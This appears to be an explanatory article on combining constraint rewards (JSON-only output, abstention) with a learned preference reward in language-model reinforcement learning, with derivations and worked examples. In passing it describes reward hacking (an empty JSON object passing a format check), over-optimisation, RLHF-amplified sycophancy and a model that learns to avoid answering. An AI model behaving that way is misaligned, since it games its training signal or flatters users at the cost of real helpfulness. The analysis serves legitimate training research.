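# Combining Constraint Rewards with a General Preference Reward in Language-Model Training

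## The two rewards and four ways to merge them

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. Later training stages, called post-training, change how it responds to people. In reinforcement learning, which makes up much of post-training, the model writes responses to a prompt, some procedure gives each response a number (its reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

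Developers often want responses that people like and that also meet a narrow requirement. To score general quality, they use a preference reward model, a neural network trained on human or AI comparisons. The narrow requirement may be that a response contains only JSON, a text format that a customer's software can read, with no other words around it. It may also be abstention, which means declining to answer when the model is unsure. For such a requirement, the developer writes or trains a constraint reward, which scores that requirement alone. The optimiser needs one number per response, so the developer has to merge the two scores. The choice of merging rule matters most when a response scores high on one and low on the other.

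### Learning a preference score from comparisons

Asking people to grade a response on an absolute scale works badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI, found that labellers could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, and asked them instead to pick the best of four continuations. They then fitted a network whose scores made those picks as probable as possible. With two responses in place of four, the recipe becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

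$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the response the labeller chose, $y^-$ the one the labeller rejected, and $r$ the score the network learns. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training lowers the loss $\log(1+e^{\,r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)})$, averaged over all the comparisons, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

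The votes used to train the reward model are noisy. On four-way choices, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment items and 46% of the summaries. A reward model averages over much of this disagreement, and a small lead in score may reflect little more than noise.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding any amount $C(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt $x$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a short proof for both pairs and longer rankings. The comparisons therefore cannot fix the zero point. The sign of a score does not show whether a response is good or bad, and a response that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. *ResponseRank*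 (2025) states that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

Developers can choose a zero by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over samples from the original model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtracted the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The reference was a stock refusal for harmlessness and the estimated 85th percentile of 64 sampled responses for helpfulness. In both cases the developer, not the labellers, decides what zero means. Wang and colleagues note that any non-linear transformation of the scores will be sensitive to the arbitrary $C(x)$.

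### Scoring one requirement

A constraint reward usually checks a yes-or-no condition, which gives it a natural zero. In the simplest kind, a program does the check. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), for example, trains a model to answer in one of several reasoning modes. Its format reward is 1 if the whole output matches a fixed text pattern, with the reasoning and the answer in separate blocks and nothing outside the wrapper, and 0 otherwise.

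Even when a program checks the format, "valid JSON" means whatever that program accepts, so two teams could both report training on a "JSON reward" and have rewarded different behaviour. The training code in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) pays a bonus for well-formed JSON. In some experiments, the code finds the JSON by the first opening and closing brackets and tries to repair broken syntax before reading it. Text around the JSON then has no penalty beyond using up part of the token limit. A strict parser applied to the entire output would reject the same response.

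Simple programs cannot check many requirements, such as a formal tone or advice suited to a beginner. For these, developers use a classifier or a judge, which is a language model that reads the response and decides whether it meets the requirement. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judge and reward models on 842 instructions with human labels for every constraint. It measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge flags. The best judge, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.681 on violations, against 0.744 for a fresh group of human annotators. The same judge scored 0.909 on constraints that the response had met, so it was worse at detecting violations. Judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on style.

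Judges also disagree with each other. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of university-level science problems with added requirements. The team gave 50 items to two judge models with the same rubric, and the verdicts differed on at least one constraint in 19 of them. The team then rewrote the rubric in more mechanical terms and counted a constraint as met only if both judges passed it.

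Abstention fits the yes-or-no pattern less well, because whether "I don't know" is the right response depends on how likely the model was to answer correctly. A reward for abstention therefore normally has at least three levels. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which trains a small model on grade-school mathematics, gives 1 point for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know", and $-\lambda$ for a wrong or unreadable answer. The penalty $\lambda$ sets how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

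### When the two rewards disagree

From here on, a conflict is a prompt on which the preference reward model scores a non-compliant response higher than a compliant one. Conflicts are common. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) added a precise instruction, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each of 160 prompts. They collected four responses to each prompt and used a program to confirm that exactly one complied. They also checked by hand that following the instruction had not made the response worse in other ways. Random scoring would rank the compliant response first 25% of the time. The best reward model did so 66.3% of the time, so it still ranked a non-compliant response first on about one prompt in three. The other twenty models in the paper's list of top models ranged from 35.0% to 61.9%.

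The result from Wen and colleagues is less favorable. They had reward models rank several responses to one instruction and measured agreement with human labels by Kendall's correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged only 0.133, though it had also led the list of Malik and colleagues. The test by Wen and colleagues differed in including constraints that no program can check, conversations of several turns, and standing instructions from a system prompt, all of which make a requirement easier to miss. Their annotators had removed pairs in which the less compliant response was better in some other respect, so better writing in those responses does not explain the low correlation.

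With JSON, the conflict usually arises when a model adds a friendly explanation around the requested object. Su and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a diaper advertisement with the entire output in JSON. Qwen3-8B, an open model, broke this instruction by writing an introductory remark and putting the JSON inside a formatted code block. After reinforcement learning with a constraint checker, it returned the raw JSON. Among the 48 prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, the gains clustered in constraints that penalise extra "helpful" text. This is evidence of what a chat model tends to write before such training, but it doesn't show how a preference reward model would have scored the two versions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that reasoning before the answer improved compliance with structural constraints such as valid JSON, but also led models to append explanations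 and commentary to outputs that were supposed to contain nothing else.

For abstention, there is evidence from testing reward models directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers and scored them with five reward models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

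Earlier reward models showed the same pattern. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. The gap of 5.89 is more informative than the individual scores because the zero point is arbitrary. The paper also found that human annotators marked down hedged text, so at least part of the bias was in the preference comparisons. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models consistently scored the same response higher when it came with a higher confidence rating. These experiments concern hedged or less confident answers. An outright "I don't know" contains no answer and could well score even lower. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests this when it says that training on human feedback can treat abstention as unhelpful, but it remains an inference from related results.

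Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that rewards for simple checkable constraints can pull a model away from the main task, because a response can satisfy the check and do little else. For example, an empty JSON object passes a check for valid JSON.

### A worked example

The theory sections all use the same small example. A user asks for information as JSON only, and the policy can respond in three ways. The scores are invented, and each response represents a family of similar ones.

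| Response | Preference score | Compliant | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete JSON | 1 | yes | 0.2 |
| B: the same JSON, wrapped in explanation | 2 | no | 0.7 |
| C: an empty object | −1 | yes | 0.1 |

The last column gives the reference policy, the model before this stage of training. It wraps its JSON in explanation 70% of the time, and its compliance rate, the share of sampled responses that meet the requirement, is 0.2 + 0.1 = 30%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller would choose B over A with a probability of 73%, even though the user wanted A, and A over C with a probability of 88%. Scores of 6, 7 and 4 would describe the same preferences, so the minus sign on C's score means nothing on its own.

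### From a reward to an update

Whatever the total reward $R$ consists of, the standard objective sets it against a cost for drifting away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the new policy favours responses that were rare under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$, which is 1 in the example, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty would be $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$ for a policy that always gave A, but only $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$ for one that always gave B. B therefore has an advantage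 before any reward is counted, because the reference policy already tends to wrap JSON.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep some variety in the output and partly to keep the text coherent in their writing tasks, since the labellers had not been asked to judge coherence. The penalty also keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. Without it, training can produce odd responses that score well but read badly. This is a case of over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

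As long as $R$ is the preference score alone, the score's arbitrary offset $C(x)$ does not change which policy is best under this objective, as *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves. The offset shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

To move towards a higher $J$, many recent training runs use GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, scores them, and computes for each an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than its group. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a work on chess-playing language models, states the formula in its basic form:

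$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward of the group, and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The KL penalty is usually a separate term in the update, not part of the advantage.

Suppose that a group of four contains one A, two Bs and one C. With the preference score as the only reward, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so A gets an advantage of 0, each B +0.82 and C −1.63. The update favours the wrapped JSON (B) and neither encourages nor discourages the response that the user wanted (A). With compliance as the only reward (1 for A and C, 0 for B), A and C each get +1 and each B gets −1, so training encourages the empty object (C) as much as the complete one (A). Merging the two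 rewards is of interest because each penalises a fault that the other does not.

Subtracting the group mean removes any offset that all the responses share. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are therefore zero and the group produces no signal.

### Four formulas

In what follows $r$ is the preference score of a response and $c$ its constraint score, normally 1 for compliant and 0 for non-compliant.

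The weighted sum adds the two, each times a fixed weight:

$$R = w_r\, r + w_c\, c$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats a weighted sum as the standard way to reduce correctness, format and user preference to one number. Su and colleagues gave constraint compliance a weight of 0.7 and a correct answer 0.3, with no general preference model in the reward. Developers often choose the weights by trial and error. In the confidence-calibration experiments with JSON output, the format bonus was 0.1 or 0.5 for one model, depending on the dataset. It was 5 for another model, which tended to collapse in training when the bonus was smaller.

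The multiplicative gate multiplies the scores instead:

$$R = c \cdot r$$

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) describes the version for several yes-or-no checks, where the product is 1 only if every check passes, so every partial success gets the same reward of 0. A similar method, the conditioned reward, gives $r$ only when $c$ has reached a threshold $\tau$. It replaces $r$ with $\mathbb{1}[c \ge \tau]\cdot r$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The developer may still reward $c$ separately.

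A hard filter discards non-compliant responses or gives all of them one lowest score $m$, whatever their quality:

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } c = 1 \\ m & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

*Video-FLAIR* uses a rule of this kind for its compliance reward, which is −2 for any invalid format and otherwise 0.5 minus a penalty for excess length. The score for an invalid format has to be lower than any score a well-formed response can get. But in the mode with a 120-word limit, a well-formed response with 720 words of reasoning would also score −2, and a longer one would score lower than a response with an invalid format.

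Constrained optimisation starts from a target. The developer names a compliance rate $d$, say 95%, and asks for the policy with the highest preference score, less the KL penalty, among those that reach it. Training handles the target through a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on the constraint that changes as training goes on:

$$R = r + \lambda\, c, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(d - \hat{c})\big)$$

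Here $\hat{c}$ is the compliance rate in the latest batch of responses and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight $\lambda$ rises while compliance is below the target and falls once compliance exceeds it. At any single step, the total is an ordinary weighted sum. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to GRPO, with costs and limits in place of scores and targets. It presents the method as an alternative to the common practice of using fixed, hand-set weights. It also distinguishes merging rewards from merging advantages. A developer can add up the rewards and compute one advantage from the total, or compute an advantage for each reward and add those up, as GDPO, a variant of GRPO, does.

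## Theory of the weighted sum

The best policy for a weighted sum with a KL penalty has an exact formula. We can use it to work out how often the policy will comply at a given weight and what happens when a non-compliant response has a very high preference score.

Write $\lambda$ for the weight on the constraint score, and set the weight on the preference score to 1:

$$R = r + \lambda\, c$$

Setting the preference weight to 1 loses no generality. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so a developer can always divide both by the preference weight. A pair of weights therefore means little until $\beta$ is known. With weights of 0.3 for preference and 0.7 for compliance, the compliance term multiplies a compliant response's probability relative to a non-compliant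 one's by about 2 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 1,100 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### The optimal policy

Take one prompt $x$ and define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by the exponential of its total reward over $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

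The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substitute this into the objective for any candidate policy $\pi$, and the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in much the same way. He also notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, that control theorists found it in the 2000s, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool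 for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the version for several weighted objectives, with the policy from the previous training round in place of the reference policy.

In the JSON example, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the complete JSON (A) gets a weight of $0.2\times e^{1} = 0.54$, the wrapped JSON (B) gets $0.7\times e^{2} = 5.17$ and the empty object (C) gets $0.1\times e^{-1} = 0.04$. Dividing by the total of 5.75 gives probabilities of 9%, 90% and 1%. Training on the preference score alone therefore cuts the compliance rate from 30% to 10%.

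### From a weight to a compliance rate

The odds of compliance are the compliance rate divided by the violation rate. Under $\pi^*$, every compliant response carries the extra factor $e^{\lambda/\beta}$ and no other response does. Adding up each group and dividing one sum by the other removes $Z$ and leaves

$$\text{odds}(\lambda) = e^{\lambda/\beta}\cdot\text{odds}(0), \qquad \text{odds}(0) = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

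Here $p$ is the reference policy's compliance rate on the prompt, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its compliant responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its non-compliant ones. If the non-compliant responses tend to score higher, $m_1/m_0$ is below 1 and training on preference alone lowers compliance.

In the example, the odds at $\lambda = 0$ are 0.58/5.17, or 0.112. A weight of 2 multiplies them by 7.4 and a weight of 4 by 54.6.

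| Weight $\lambda$ | A: complete JSON | B: wrapped JSON | C: empty object | Compliance rate | Average preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 10% | 1.89 |
| 2 | 42% | 55% | 3% | 45% | 1.49 |
| 4 | 81% | 14% | 5% | 86% | 1.03 |
| 5.13 | 89% | 5% | 6% | 95% | 0.93 |

The ratio of A to C, the empty object, is about 15 to 1 in every row. The constraint reward gives both the same amount, so it cannot affect their ratio. Only the preference score and the reference policy keep the empty object rare. At the weight that brings compliance to 95%, the empty object is slightly more common than the wrapped JSON, although its preference score is three points lower.

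Setting the odds equal to those of a target rate $d$ and solving for the weight gives

$$\lambda_d = \beta\left[\log\frac{d}{1-d} + \log\frac{1-p}{p} + \log\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right]$$

The three terms measure how strict the target is, how often the reference policy already violates the requirement, and how much the preference score favours violations. In the example, they are 2.94, 0.85 and 1.34 for a 95% target, for a total of 5.13. Raising the target to 99% adds 1.65 to this total, and no finite weight achieves 100%.

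Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a special case of this formula. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, and subtract a penalty from the preference reward for each sycophantic response. Their target is the reference policy's rate of sycophancy, so that training does not make the model more sycophantic. The terms for the target and the starting rate then cancel, leaving only the preference term. In the JSON example, the corresponding weight is 1.34, which only restores compliance to its original 30%. They prove that, among all policies that meet their limit, the penalised policy has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that preference training alone would give. They did not train a model with the penalty.

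In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derives a similar formula for GRPO with a single yes-or-no reward and no preference score. The odds of success are again the reference policy's odds times an exponential, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exponent. His theorem assumes that the reference policy succeeds at least occasionally. The weighted sum needs the same assumption, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor leaves them at zero. If a model never returns bare JSON, a larger weight will not help, and the developer has to teach the format some other way first, for example with written demonstrations.

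### One weight on many prompts

Both $p$ and $m_1/m_0$ depend on the prompt, so a single weight produces different compliance rates on different prompts. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, and preference training alone would give them compliance rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. The middle row is the JSON example, and $\beta$ is 1 throughout.

| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 6.5$ |
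|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where the model rarely complies | 1% | 36% | 87% |
| The JSON example | 10% | 86% | 99% |
| Prompts where it often complies | 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Average | 20% | 73% | 95% |

A weight of 6.5 brings average compliance to 95%, but the model still fails on the hardest prompts about one time in eight. On the easier prompts, the weight is higher than a 95% target requires, so the model loses some preference score for very little extra compliance.

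Shapira and colleagues found direct evidence that the preference term varies between prompts and can change sign. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. To test whether this gap predicts behaviour, they sampled several responses from an ordinary chat model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples rose, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the others. Some of these prompts would therefore need a large penalty on agreement, while others would need none.

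The formula could in principle supply a separate weight for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues think this would take too much computation at scale and might not generalize to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty that meets the limit on average. A weight learned during training can also enforce the limit only on average if all prompts share it.

### Compensation

In a sum, a high value of one term can make up for a low value of another. A non-compliant response has a higher total than a compliant one whenever its preference score is more than $\lambda$ points higher, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the constraint reward.

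With a weight of 5.13, the wrapped JSON scores 2 and the complete JSON 6.13, so the weight looks high enough. Now suppose that the reference policy also produces, once in a thousand samples, a non-compliant response with a preference score of 10. The exponential multiplies its reference probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The compliance rate under the optimal policy drops from 95% to 78%, and this one response accounts for most of the violations. A learned reward model can easily give unusual text such a score by mistake, and training favours responses that score highly. Shapira and colleagues similarly note that, in training on the preference reward alone, a few rare responses with extreme scores can move a behaviour in the opposite direction from the one the average scores suggest.

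A developer can limit this by bounding the preference score. If all scores lie between −3 and 3, any weight above 6 gives every compliant response a higher total reward than any non-compliant one. Some violations still remain, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. As the weight grows without limit, these violations disappear and the weighted sum becomes the hard filter.

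Compensation also works in the other direction. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 3, the empty object has a higher total than the wrapped JSON, even though the wrapped version contains all the information the user asked for and a person could extract it by hand. Whether that ranking is right depends on the use, and it may be right for software that crashes on any extra text.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, argue that weighted sums have two problems. Several slightly positive scores can offset one that is dangerously low, and a point gained on a property that is already satisfactory counts as much as one gained on a property that is failing. A larger weight helps only partly with either problem, because it increases the penalty for a violation but keeps that penalty the same however good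 or bad the response already is.

### Which trade-offs a weight can reach

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) restates the classical result that maximising a weighted sum with strictly positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal solution. For a developer, it matters more whether the converse holds, so that any given Pareto-optimal trade-off can be produced by some choice of weights.

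With a KL penalty and a yes-or-no constraint, exactly one weight $\lambda$ gives each compliance rate between 0 and 1, because by the odds formula the rate rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as $\lambda$ goes from very negative to very positive. The optimal policy at that weight, $\pi^*$, also has the highest preference score after the KL penalty of any policy with the same compliance rate. If another policy with that rate had a higher score, its total would also be higher, since the constraint term would be the same for both. This would contradict the fact that $\pi^*$ has the highest total.

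Dymetman proves a more general version that covers several rewards. Each possible response corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its scores. For any set of average scores strictly inside the smallest convex shape containing all these points, some choice of weights produces those averages with the least possible divergence from the reference policy. Some of the weights may be negative.

Without the KL penalty, A's total in the example is $1+\lambda$ and B's is 2. The best policy gives B every time when $\lambda$ is below 1 and A every time when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two are tied, and every mixture is equally good. A developer can't get 60% compliance by choosing a weight, because the only weight that allows 60% also allows every other rate. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the general geometry, in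 which the achievable averages form a solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and anything between corners requires a mixture.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that, in reinforcement learning with several rewards, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. Even with randomisation, the weights sometimes give poor control over which policy is found.

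A variant of the example shows that a weighted sum can fail to rank a response first at any weight. Suppose a judge gives half marks to JSON with a one-line introduction, and this response has a preference score of 1.4. Its total is $1.4 + 0.5\lambda$, which is at least as high as B's only if $\lambda$ is at least 1.2, and at least as high as A's only if $\lambda$ is at most 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions. A policy that gives A and B equally often does better on average, with a preference score of 1.5 and the same half marks. But each user gets only one response, and getting either bare JSON or JSON in a long explanation is not equivalent to getting JSON with a one-line introduction.

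A small KL penalty behaves much like none. With $\beta$ at 0.1, moving the weight from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the compliance rate in the example from 0.2% to 98%. This may be one reason developers who train with a weak penalty find weights hard to tune. The guarantee that every trade-off can be reached with some weight also rests on the assumptions that the policy can place any probability on any response to each prompt separately and that training finds the exact optimum. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, and training stops before the optimum.

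### A sum that works like "and"

Wang and colleagues address compensation by changing the scores before adding them. They assume the developer wants a response that is good on every property at once. A response is good on a property if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of this as $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference response.

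For a single property, their ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by the probability that the response is good, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The optimal policy for a reward $u$ multiplies by $e^{u/\beta}$. The two agree when $u$ is the logarithm of the probability of being good:

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

For several properties, they want the probability that the response is good on all of them. Individual reward models cannot supply this, because each covers only its own property. Wang and colleagues therefore assume independence: for a given prompt and response, whether a labeller judges it good on one property has no bearing on the judgement for another. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, its logarithm is a sum, and the developer can add the transformed scores:

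$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Their example compares two responses on two properties. One response has a 90% chance of being good on each property, and the other has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds. This gives $9\times 9 = 81$ for the balanced response and $0.818\times 99 = 81$ for the lopsided one, so the raw sum gives both responses the same score. After the transformation, the comparison is between $0.9\times0.9 = 0.81$ and $0.45\times0.99 = 0.45$, so with $\beta = 1$ training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

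The transformation also limits the reward for improving responses that are already good. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's probability by about 10 under the raw score, but by only 1.01 under the transformed one. A response exactly at the reference level can gain at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, from improving on one property, while a fall to a 1% chance lowers its score by 3.9. This limits how much a gain on one property can compensate for a loss on the other, but does not rule out compensation. Well below the reference, the transformed score is almost the same as the raw difference, so between two responses that fail badly on both properties, a point gained on one still makes up for a point lost on the other.

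### The PALM-2 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested this on PALM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, with public comparison data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each property, then ran reinforcement learning at many strengths of the KL penalty. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best, 0.6. The transformed scores used reference levels instead of weights, and the team set the helpfulness level at the estimated 75th percentile of the starting model's responses.

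A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. Policies trained on the transformed sum won more often than those trained on the raw sum at every level of KL divergence. The raw-sum policies' win rate fell as they moved further from the starting model, which is a sign of over-optimisation. They also tended to score high on one property and low on the other, while the transformed-sum policies had more balanced scores.

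The transformation could have helped by enforcing the "and" or simply by discouraging over-optimisation. To separate the two effects, the team also sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model, without any training, and kept the one with the highest combined score. The transformed sum performed better in this test too. It also performed better in the training runs at low KL divergence, where there was little over-optimisation to prevent. The team attributes these results mainly to the "and".

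In a further test on helpfulness alone, neither half of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because the offset is the same for all responses to a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 for all prompts gave worse results than using the raw reward.

The comparison is fairer than many because the team tuned the baseline's weight, but the scoring still favours their method in two ways. The measure of success itself required both properties, and the larger reward model was trained on the same comparison data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

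### Independence for format and abstention

The experiment covered only helpfulness and harmlessness. For a JSON constraint checked by a strict parser, independence holds trivially, because the prompt and response fully determine the verdict, leaving no variation that could correlate with anything else. But the probability of compliance is then either 1 or 0, so its logarithm is either 0 or minus infinity, and the method becomes a hard filter.

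Independence is more doubtful when a judge model replaces the parser, because the judge and the preference reward model may be built on similar language models, and both could score the same polished but faulty text too highly. How much this matters depends on the probabilities. If each property has a 90% chance of being good, the chance that both are good lies between 80% and 90%. If the chances are 45% and 99%, the joint chance lies between 44% and 45%. The ranking in the example from Wang and colleagues therefore stays the same whatever the correlation. With two probabilities of 50%, however, the joint chance could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

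Abstention is often in that middle range. Suppose a model is 50% sure of an answer, and labellers would call the answer both helpful and honest if it is right, and neither if it is wrong. The chance that both judgements are favourable is then 50%, but multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives 25%. If "I don't know" has a 30% chance of counting as helpful and a 95% chance of counting as honest, its product is 28.5%. The transformed sum would therefore rank abstaining above answering, even though answering is more likely to be judged both helpful and honest. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever both rewards depend on whether the answer is correct and neither reward model can determine this.

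### A later alternative

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proposed a different transformation, based on the economic idea that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The transformed reward grows logarithmically above a threshold and falls linearly below it, with an adjustable slope. They applied the transformation to the harmlessness reward of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and added the unchanged helpfulness reward. They then used a larger Gemma model to compare the resulting model with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The model trained on the plain sum had picked up odd habits, such as stating in a reply about hot dog toppings that it was not a doctor.

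These results are weaker evidence for the logarithm than the headline figures suggest. The team tuned the transformation's settings with a grid search, but the baseline gave both rewards a weight of 1. The best slope below the threshold was 2, which for low-scoring responses is the same as doubling the harmlessness weight. When the team kept that slope but removed the logarithm, the win rates were 65% and 60%, so the logarithm mostly traded some helpfulness for harmlessness. Setting the slope back to 1 while keeping the logarithm lowered the helpfulness win rate to 7%, because the model began to avoid answering.

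The two teams also disagree about the threshold. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used 0 for every prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that a similar fixed reference hurt performance. The tests differ in the reward they transformed, the model and the shape of the curve. Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not run the earlier method for comparison, so it is unclear which difference explains the result.

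## Theory of products, conditions and hard filters

Under a weighted sum, a high enough preference score can always make up for a violation. Multiplying the scores instead seems to prevent this, because a constraint score of 0 makes the product 0 whatever the preference score is. But the product also depends on where zero falls on the preference scale, and that position is arbitrary.

### The zero point of a product

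In the JSON example, the product $c\cdot r$ is 1 for the complete JSON (A), 0 for the wrapped JSON (B) and −1 for the empty object (C). With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces them in 42%, 55% and 3% of its responses. The wrapped JSON is still the most common because the reference policy already favoured it and its reward is only one point below that of the complete JSON. Although its preference score of 2 is multiplied by 0, its reward is also higher than that of the compliant empty object.

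Subtracting 3 from every preference score leaves the reward model's predicted comparisons unchanged but completely changes the trained policy.

| Preference scores of A, B, C | Products | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| −2, −1, −4 | −2, 0, −4 | 4% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 4, 5, 2 | 4, 0, 2 | 88% | 6% | 6% |

Adding $k$ to every preference score turns the product into $c\,(r+k) = c\,r + k\,c$, so the shift acts as an extra constraint reward with weight $k$. A shift of −3, for example, subtracts three points from the reward when the policy complies. The offset of a preference score can differ from prompt to prompt, so a developer who multiplies raw scores by $c$ puts an unknown and possibly negative weight on the constraint for each prompt.

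GRPO subtracts the group mean, but this doesn't solve the problem because the offset applies only to the compliant responses. For a group of one A, two Bs and one C, the second row of the table gives advantages of −0.30 for A, +0.90 for each B and −1.51 for C, so the update discourages A, the response the user wanted.

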